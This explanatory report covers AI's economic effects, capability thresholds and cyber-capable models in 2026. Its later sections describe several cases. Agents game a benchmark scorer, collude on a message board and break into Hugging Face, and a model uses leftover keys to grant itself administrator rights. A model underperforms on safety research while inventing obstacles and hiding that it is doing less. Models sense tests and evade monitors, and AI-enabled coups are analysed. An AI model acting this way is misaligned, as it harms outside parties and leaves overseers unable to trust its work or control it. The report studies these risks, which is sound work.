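The test doesn't show that people are more reliable than models. On the original questions, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' score on one try, and nobody asked people to answer 16 times. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models should do better on ordinary questions that people find equally easy.

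A small gain in reliability can also make checking unnecessary. If an undetected mistake costs a firm $1,000 and checking a result costs $20, the firm should check every result while the error rate is above 2% and stop once it falls below that. The firm could therefore stop checking if a new model cut the error rate from 3% to 1%, even though that model might score only slightly higher on a benchmark. But if a mistake costs $1 million, checking remains worthwhile until the error rate falls to 1 in 50,000. This is one reason to expect AI to transform routine office work sooner than medicine or aviation.

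### Users, revenue and jobs in 2026

People have adopted AI extremely fast. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, up from just over 800 million a year earlier and 100 million in 2023. Benjamin Todd calculated in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July.

That is a lot of money for two companies, but less than 0.1% of world output. Revenue understates how useful AI is, because many people use it for free and competition pushes prices down. But the number of users overstates how much work AI does. Slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute essay give an older estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Agents can now work for hours on their own, so the time people spend using AI is no longer a good measure either.

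The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed firms with a combined 3.5 to 5 million employees until June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. Employment at these firms had grown by about 6% overall since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that language models could help with.

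Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Several details point towards AI as the cause. The losses are concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or grown where they mainly use it to help with their own work. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer jobs, or allow for rising interest rates. It comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs, and base pay has hardly changed.

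But they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Exposed and unexposed jobs had already followed different paths during the pandemic. In a related comparison, employment of young workers fell 18 percentage points further in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees halves that difference to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work leaves 8 points, which could easily be chance. Education might be the real cause of the difference, or AI might affect occupations with more graduates more strongly because models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the US and the UK.

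The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found a larger gap in November, with 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict (*1m+ missing jobs*, Axios, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This gap, too, comes from people firms never hired, and AI is only one possible cause. The 1.5 million figure also depends on whether the old trend would have continued without AI. The ADP figures look healthier partly because they include only firms that stayed in the sample throughout, which tend to grow faster than average.

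Evidence from other countries is weaker. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), the Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but found no clear fall in the total number of workers. According to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026), Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so a generally weak market for new workers may explain much of the change.

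Even AI that does a job well may not reduce employment in it. Narayanan gives the example of translation, where AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago but the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. The number of radiologists has grown since 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said people should stop training them. When AI makes work cheaper, demand for it can rise, and people still do the parts that AI can't. Jobs would be less secure if AI could also do those parts.

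### What a break would look like

So far, the data fit the bottleneck pattern. People have adopted AI quickly, but total employment has held up, and the clearest change is in hiring for entry-level jobs made up largely of tasks that AI does well. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect roughly this from a technology that spreads faster than organisations can adapt to it.

Slow growth today is weak evidence about AGI and can't show that some tasks will stay out of AI's reach. Someone who expects explosive growth once AI can do everything should also expect partial automation to have modest effects. In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, growth looks the same for 75 years whether AI eventually takes over every task or leaves some to people forever.

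In the faster simulation, all machines improve as quickly as computers have, and economic growth starts at 4.2% a year and passes 6% by 2030. Several years of growth above 4%, outside a recovery from recession, would be strong evidence that AI had raised growth above its past trend. If growth is still about 2% in 2030, the faster simulation is wrong, at least about the timing.

Employment data could show a break earlier. The gap for young workers might spread to experienced ones, or firms might start laying people off rather than just not replacing those who leave. Wages would help explain such a break. While people do the essential tasks that AI can't, AI should make their work more valuable and raise their wages. If their wages began to fall towards the cost of running an AI, that would suggest that AI was taking over those tasks too.

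Another measure is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. In American business, this share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, or about 0.4 percentage points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. In Restrepo's model, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of computing power. A rise of several points a year would be hard to explain by ordinary automation, although high profits could produce one for a year or two.

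These figures measure AI's effects on production, and harm could come sooner. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to make an economy much richer, but an attacker has to break only one, for example by hacking the financial system.

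## When can a single model endanger the public?

A few people misusing one capable model may be enough to endanger the public, even before the technology spreads into products, workplaces and institutions. Suppose a billion people can use a model, and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, would attempt a serious attack. If the model raises each attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 2%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 1 to 20.

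The danger also depends on what an attacker needs besides the model. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, while a hacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. A new model could therefore do serious harm soonest in cybersecurity, where the evidence is also best.

### High and Critical

Developers try to identify dangerous models by setting capability thresholds, levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets them in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the company can measure it and describe a plausible path from it to such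 harm. The harm must also be something people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

The cybersecurity thresholds refer to exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of a software flaw. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed.

| | High | Critical |
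|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general goal alone |
| The danger | Many more attacks of familiar kinds | Attacks without precedent, including a catastrophe caused by someone acting alone |
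| What OpenAI requires | Protection against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI plans no release; until it has specified adequate standards, development must halt |

A criminal gang today can attack only as many well-protected targets as its best hackers have time for. A model with High capability already loosens that limit. With a model at the Critical level, the number of sophisticated attacks would depend mainly on how much computing power the gang could buy.

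AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised OpenAI for not having worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities, and expressed some concern about where the framework set its cybersecurity thresholds. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to stop but did not specify what would allow it to start again. OpenAI was still setting some of the requirements in August 2026, when it already had a model that might be Critical.

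### How OpenAI assessed Astra

The first warning came from capture-the-flag challenges, fairly simple tests in which the player breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% on these challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI began planning as if each new model could reach High cybersecurity capability, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

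The score rose from 27% to 76% in three months, but the size of that rise depended partly on the starting score. In the simple formula that relates ability to scores on problems of similar difficulty, it takes a gain in ability of about 2.1 points. The same gain would have raised a score of 2% to only 15%.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of surprising results. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's first measures were to stop any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including during training. It had already paused some training after other OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging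 Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for stronger safeguards.

The assessment ended on 1 September, when OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold, the first model it had placed at that level. By then, capture-the-flag tests were no help in deciding this because the best models solved nearly all the challenges.

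A harder benchmark, ExploitBench, had a similar problem. It asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in a browser component, and Astra got full marks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that Astra may have remembered some answers. On one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed too recently for Astra to have learned about them. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, and found and used two zero-days.

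The strongest evidence came from laboratory attacks on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, then supervised it without contributing ideas. Astra broke through a widely used browser's protections in 29 hours, but the experts then realised that the copy they had tested lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the official release. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

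Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place.

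These results are hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the threshold, which requires success against "many" hardened systems, when OpenAI's experts reported two. The testers' results might differ because OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents for many hours, or because the testers define "hardened" differently. OpenAI's decision looks like a sensible precaution, but it depended on how OpenAI interpreted the threshold. A company in a greater hurry could have used the same evidence to call Astra a very strong High.

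### The safeguards on release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with several layers of protection. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and other programs check conversations and block dangerous answers. Accounts that look risky get a more cautious version of the model or lose access. Another monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop the model if it seems to be attacking something on its own initiative.

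Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cybersecurity requests in a test using a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once, so the model's other protections matter too. Four private firms tested Astra with all its protections and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see more of the system than an ordinary user. OpenAI's own testers did find some, which the company says it has dealt with.

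The most effective safeguard may be that most people don't get the model's full abilities. OpenAI gives vetted defenders a less restricted version through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On one kind of legitimate security work, showing that a flaw can be exploited, the same underlying model, Astra, completed 2.4% of tasks with the ordinary restrictions and 92% with Daybreak Blue. A Critical rating therefore describes what the model could do for someone who got past the restrictions or stole it, which is much more than it will do for an ordinary customer.

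Limiting access can help a great deal even if the vetting is poor. In the earlier example, a billion users included 1,000 attackers, and the model led to 20 successful attacks. If only 10,000 people had access and one in a thousand of them was an attacker, there would be ten attackers and an expected 0.2 successful attacks. That is a hundredth as many as before, even though each user would be a thousand times more likely to be an attacker.

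Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because the system card only summarises OpenAI's internal report on the safeguards, and the company's own leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. One layer of the safeguards had also become weaker. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to.

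OpenAI's cheaper line of models reached the Critical rating within eleven weeks of the flagship. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, only High in cybersecurity. But according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both GPT-6.2 Astra and the new GPT-6.2 Sol were Critical when they came out on 17 November. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for self-improvement, which the framework defines as equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with what those researchers had in 2024.

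### Two results in cryptography

Other results from 2026 show that what OpenAI's tests measured also exists outside the laboratory. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to withstand future quantum computers. Digital signatures prove who sent a message or published a piece of software. Claude found the weakness in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, after experts had examined HAWK for two years.

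The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Breaking a key with 128 bits of strength takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. Breaking one with 64 bits takes about 2⁶⁴, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer and could be within reach of a large organisation.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had put it into use, so the discovery did no harm and probably prevented some. The same capability would have been far more dangerous if a criminal or a government had used it to find the weakness a few years after banks and software companies adopted HAWK, because they could have kept the weakness secret and forged signatures.

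The second result concerns RSA, an older and very widely used system whose security depends on how hard it is to split a large number into its prime factors. Since 2020, the largest number publicly factored from a well-known RSA challenge had been 829 bits long. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent on September 3, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude on September 19.

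The agents adapted existing software and didn't discover a new way to factor numbers, so the records are less surprising than the HAWK result. Most websites now use keys of at least 2,048 bits, which are much harder to break. But Weis said many organisations with large numbers of AI chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old equipment still relies on. A task that once took a specialist team can become dangerous when AI makes the expertise widely available, even without new science.

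### Biology

The official ratings in biology are lower and have changed less. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as High, which means it might give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A Critical rating would mean the model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without people.

OpenAI calls the High rating precautionary. Astra passed three of the four tests OpenAI uses for that level. It scored about 56% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, while virologists averaged 22%. But it scored below the strongest experts on a test about correcting laboratory procedures. None of these tests shows whether a novice could do the work by hand. Astra did not reach the Critical level on any of the four tests OpenAI now uses for that level.

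The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the non-profit SecureBio, found mixed changes in the new model "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". GPT-6.2 Astra gained about three points on virology questions but did worse on some other tests. The report's most important finding was that, with the outer layer of protection switched off, an early version refused only 2% of requests on one especially sensitive test, where earlier models had refused them all. OpenAI corrected this before release, and the version with full protection had refused every request throughout. A new model can therefore be more dangerous than the last without being more capable, if its safeguards get worse and nobody checks.

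The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes similar uncertainty at several developers, which added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. According to the review, it is also hard to judge how much practical obstacles still hold people back. Those obstacles make a sudden rise in danger less likely than in cybersecurity, but an engineered pathogen would be much harder to recall than faulty software.

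### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models, and often get them first. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a specialised version of Astra, introduced on 5 November, for finding and fixing flaws. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after it received the reports. The same model could also help attackers, since it turned 948 known flaws in the Linux operating system into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

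How much an early start helps defenders depends on whether a model finds the same flaws in every search. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defenders' model finds 90, which they fix. If those are the only ones a model of that ability can find, an attacker who gets the same model later will find nothing. But if each search turns up a random 90%, the attacker can expect to find nine of the ten that remain, and may need only one. Defenders would then have to search repeatedly. They would also have to search again with each successor system, because a more capable model could find flaws that the last one missed.

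A mathematical proof can avoid this race. If software has been proved free of a certain kind of error, even a more capable attacker can't find one there. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing flaws it had found. A computer can check each proof. Writing such proofs used to be extremely slow. For example, verifying the core of a single operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

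However, each proof covers only a specific claim. One, for example, shows that certain simple test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or stop an employee from giving away a password. The 123 libraries are also a tiny part of the software that people depend on.

Finding and fixing software flaws protects people only if they install the fixes. A browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to test an update before installing it, and some old devices never receive one. AI has sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the replacement of old equipment. Defenders could still gain the advantage in the long run, because they can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, but the years before then may be more dangerous.

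### How long restricted access lasts

Access limits work only while nobody else offers the same abilities without such limits. Some developers publish a model's weights, the internal numbers that make it work, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. Users can then retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't monitor them, close their accounts or take the model back.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If that gap holds, an open-weight model with the hacking abilities that Astra had in September 2026 would appear in March or April 2027. The gap could change, for instance if a developer withheld its strongest model or removed dangerous knowledge from it. Running a very large model also takes expensive hardware, so organised criminals and governments would benefit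 before most lone attackers.

OpenAI's restrictions therefore mostly delay the danger, and how much the delay helps depends on how quickly defenders repair vulnerable systems. If they halve the number of vulnerable systems every two months, about 12% will remain vulnerable after six months. If each halving takes six months, half will. Slow repairs could leave the public facing almost the same danger six months after a restricted release, when no company would be able to switch the model off.

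The first Critical model matters beyond its direct effects because it is an early warning of what will probably become widely available. Software firms, hospitals and water companies may make the most important decisions in the months that follow.

### Breaks or lines on a slope

OpenAI's ratings move in steps, but the abilities they describe rise more smoothly. The company rated GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. Bot Mutiny gives their scores on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, as 32.1% and 48.5%. That is a large improvement, but no point between the two scores marks a change in the kind of danger. The count of Linux exploits rose more than fivefold over GPT-5.6 Sol, so the size of the jump depends heavily on the test and on which models are compared.

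Developers don't treat the thresholds as exact either. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, nearly four weeks before it decided that the model had. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies safeguards before a model reaches its thresholds, and in April 2026 it added another set of levels to track. Both practices make more sense if risk rises gradually with capability than if it jumps at a known point.

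The danger may still rise sharply at some nearby level of ability. An attack either gets into a system or it doesn't, so a slightly more capable model can open a target that was previously safe. Something similar could happen across a whole country. If attackers learn of 100 new flaws a month and defenders fix 110, the number of flaws available to attackers shrinks. If a better model lets attackers learn of 120 a month and defenders work no faster, that number grows every month. This tipping point depends as much on defenders as on the model, so no test of a model alone can locate it, and it will differ between browsers and hospital equipment.

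The evidence therefore supports treating Critical as a cutoff on a continuum, set near the point where a shortage of skilled people is no longer the main limit on sophisticated attacks. A slightly different cutoff would have been just as defensible. Having one still mattered because it committed OpenAI in advance to protecting a Critical model during development. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened those protections.

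## Could people lose control, or a few gain too much power?

The people running an AI system could lose control of it, or a small group could use AI to seize power that nobody else could win back. These outcomes might be permanent, unlike a cyberattack, after which a hospital can restore its files and a software firm can fix the flaw that let the attacker in. If so, the time *T* that people need to undo a mistake would have no limit in the earlier formula for harm, *r* × *T*.

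### Ability, motive and opportunity

To escape control, an AI system would need the ability to act against people's wishes, a motive for doing so, and an opportunity that safeguards had left open. Evaluators can rule out the danger by showing that any one of these is missing, and in 2025 a lack of ability was the easiest to show.

In August 2025, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through any of three routes. The first was automated AI research, in which AI makes researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise causes a rapid intelligence explosion. The second was rogue replication, in which a system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people, and evades shutdown. The third was sabotage of the AI company.

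In November 2025, METR extended its conclusion about research and replication to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and to whatever OpenAI might develop over the next six months, if the trend held. Its deliberately pessimistic projection for April 2026 was a time horizon of about 13 hours, and it thought even 20 hours would be too short for either route. It left sabotage out this time. METR had trouble deciding which kinds to count, and thought a convincing answer might require working much more closely with OpenAI.

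Within a few months, METR could no longer rely as heavily on the models' lack of ability. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR asked whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

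The agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an opponent. When a task was hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish it or to appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

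The two verdicts are compatible because agents inside a company can use its computers without paying for them, so a small rogue deployment takes much less ability than rogue replication. But the later verdict is less reassuring, and METR expected such deployments to become much harder to shut down within months. All four companies stayed in the exercise, but any of them could have withdrawn silently if it disliked what METR was finding.

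### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on the hacking benchmark ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which had weaker safeguards than its public products and were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

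The incident seems to have started with impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the correct answer to any task without solving it. But they had read that the scorer would also check how they got the answer, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face was mostly a search for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers, so they could have submitted them days earlier and received full marks.

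Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack when it was busiest. Of these agents, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, two thirds mentioned shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Some agents gave up on their own tasks to run experiments that could only benefit the others.

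Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that actually alerted anyone.

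The agents in the break-in showed no sign of planning to gain lasting power, which gives some support to Rohin Shah's argument that models trained on tasks of limited length won't learn to seek it. But to get a better score on a test, they collected access and credentials that would be useful for almost any purpose. Bostrom had predicted that most aims would give a machine reason to acquire resources, and the break-in suggests that even a trivial, short-term aim can be enough.

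People were also slow to notice. OpenAI has traced the first message between agents to 12 May, during training. One of its teams saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant it was. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, and agents built a new one within days. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, 68 days after the first message, and the same day agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

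People then regained control. OpenAI stopped the test runs and locked the research model away, and says the events did not affect customer data. But access could remain after the agents that obtained it were gone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a different internal model, from the same family as Astra, came across security keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to give itself administrator rights.

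The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and excluded everything after 13 July. They had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

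### Whether newer models behave better

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the usual product safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This could mean OpenAI removed the tendency, or that Astra recognised what the test was for. Transformer reports that Astra mentioned the possibility of being tested much more often than Sol did. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its own tests of Astra much less useful.

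Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 raises the same problem. In November, Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But it was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a UK AI Security Institute test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

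Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of the tests it is given and behaves perfectly in those, but oversteps in half of the rest. Testers would see it overstep only 2% of the time. In real work that looked nothing like a test, it would overstep half the time. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 or Astra behaves like this, but a low rate of overstepping in tests can't rule it out. This is a mild version of the problem behind MIRI's first-attempt argument. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that companies let METR study real internal incidents and investigate whether training may be hiding evidence of worse misalignment.

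*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), from OpenAI, reports the most worrying finding about a released model. During ordinary safety research work, OpenAI staff saw Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. They then compared its results on matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when they described the work as safety research and about 16% when they described it as capabilities research, and it did not disclose that it was doing less. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

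The drop went along with ethical doubts in Astra's reasoning. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks it would arguably have been right to refuse many of the tasks openly. So the motive may not have been bad. But researchers who wrongly believe they are getting a model's best work have lost some control over it, whatever its reasons. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and newer models are generally becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not find the exact cause. The behaviour is a small-scale form of sabotage, the threat that METR had found hardest to define a year earlier.

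### Whether people decide how much power AI gets

The agents got access to Hugging Face that nobody had granted them, which is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a capable system has only as much power as people grant it.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, puts the responsibility on people. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented" the incident. In her view, talk of autonomous machines lets OpenAI avoid blame while making its products look unstoppable. Lawfare similarly says the company's apology doubled as an advertisement.

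The facts largely support her about OpenAI. The company let supposedly isolated agents share a system where they could leave messages, ran them with reduced safeguards, and failed to act on what one of its teams had seen. If it had cut the test machines off completely, these agents could not have reached Hugging Face. "Perfectly" is harder to defend as a general rule, because the agents used flaws that neither company knew about, and most useful agents need some connection to other systems. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

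AI agents are harder to contain in large numbers. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in its containment, a single agent will almost certainly fail. With 20,000 agents, there is about an 86% chance that at least one succeeds, and if they can communicate, the rest can then use the gap too.

"People decide" also doesn't specify which people. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests, and its own limits failed because of another company's choices. Astra's weak safety research is a different kind of exception, since OpenAI deliberately gave the model that work but lost control over how the model did it.

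Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is therefore a reasonable goal for engineers but a poor description of AI in 2026. Even so, none of these cases was irreversible. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, which argues that loss of control could permanently disempower humanity, accepts that the incidents have not caused significant damage. They show that AI now has much of the ability it would need to take lasting control, and that careless companies give it the opportunity. There is less evidence that AI has a motive to do so.

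### AI-enabled coups

Perfectly obedient AI would remove the danger of misalignment but could increase the danger that a few people seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI can do these people's work, their refusal will no longer be an obstacle to a coup.

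Suppose a plot needs 200 people, each with an independent 3% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.2% (0.97²⁰⁰). If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 74%. In practice, plotters pick people they trust, and many others wait to see who is winning before taking sides, but a plot that needs fewer people is still much easier to hide.

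Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- A head of state or a general could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might then spread through a government or an army as they adopt it.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

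The main objection is that AI capabilities spread quickly. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a group with a better model would soon face opponents with something similar. Zuckerberg wants to spread AI on purpose. Giella reports that he called it "inherently problematic" to think AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power would be safe.

Spreading capabilities is a good but incomplete answer to exclusive access. A coup may take only days, and publishing a model's weights does not give anyone the chips to run it. A group with a hundred times as many chips as its opponents could run about a hundred times as many copies of the same model. Spreading capabilities helps less with the other two routes. An army of loyal machines would obey its commander even if every citizen had an equally capable model on a laptop, and a secret loyalty becomes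 more dangerous as more institutions adopt the model that contains it.

One reason for calm in 2026 is that soldiers and police officers are still people. A model can plan the arrest of a parliament but can't carry it out. The danger would grow as armies replaced people with drones and robots, though that will probably happen more slowly than the models improve. A leader who already controlled a government might need fewer of them, because AI could do the surveillance and paperwork that now require thousands of officials.

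### A decisive lead between states

A country might also use AI to dominate other countries. Bostrom called a lead large enough for this a decisive strategic advantage. In normal times, a lead of a few months in AI would rarely matter so much, but an intelligence explosion could widen it. If one country is three months ahead of another when its AI research becomes ten times as fast, it will make two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace before the other country reaches the same point. Even if the follower then speeds up by the same amount, it won't close that gap.

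The leader would have to keep its methods secret, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt anyone can do for long. It would also have to turn better software into military power. To be safe from retaliation, a country would need to disable nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, including those on submarines, and it could lose several cities if it made a mistake. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from dominating Eastern Europe or building a bomb of its own.

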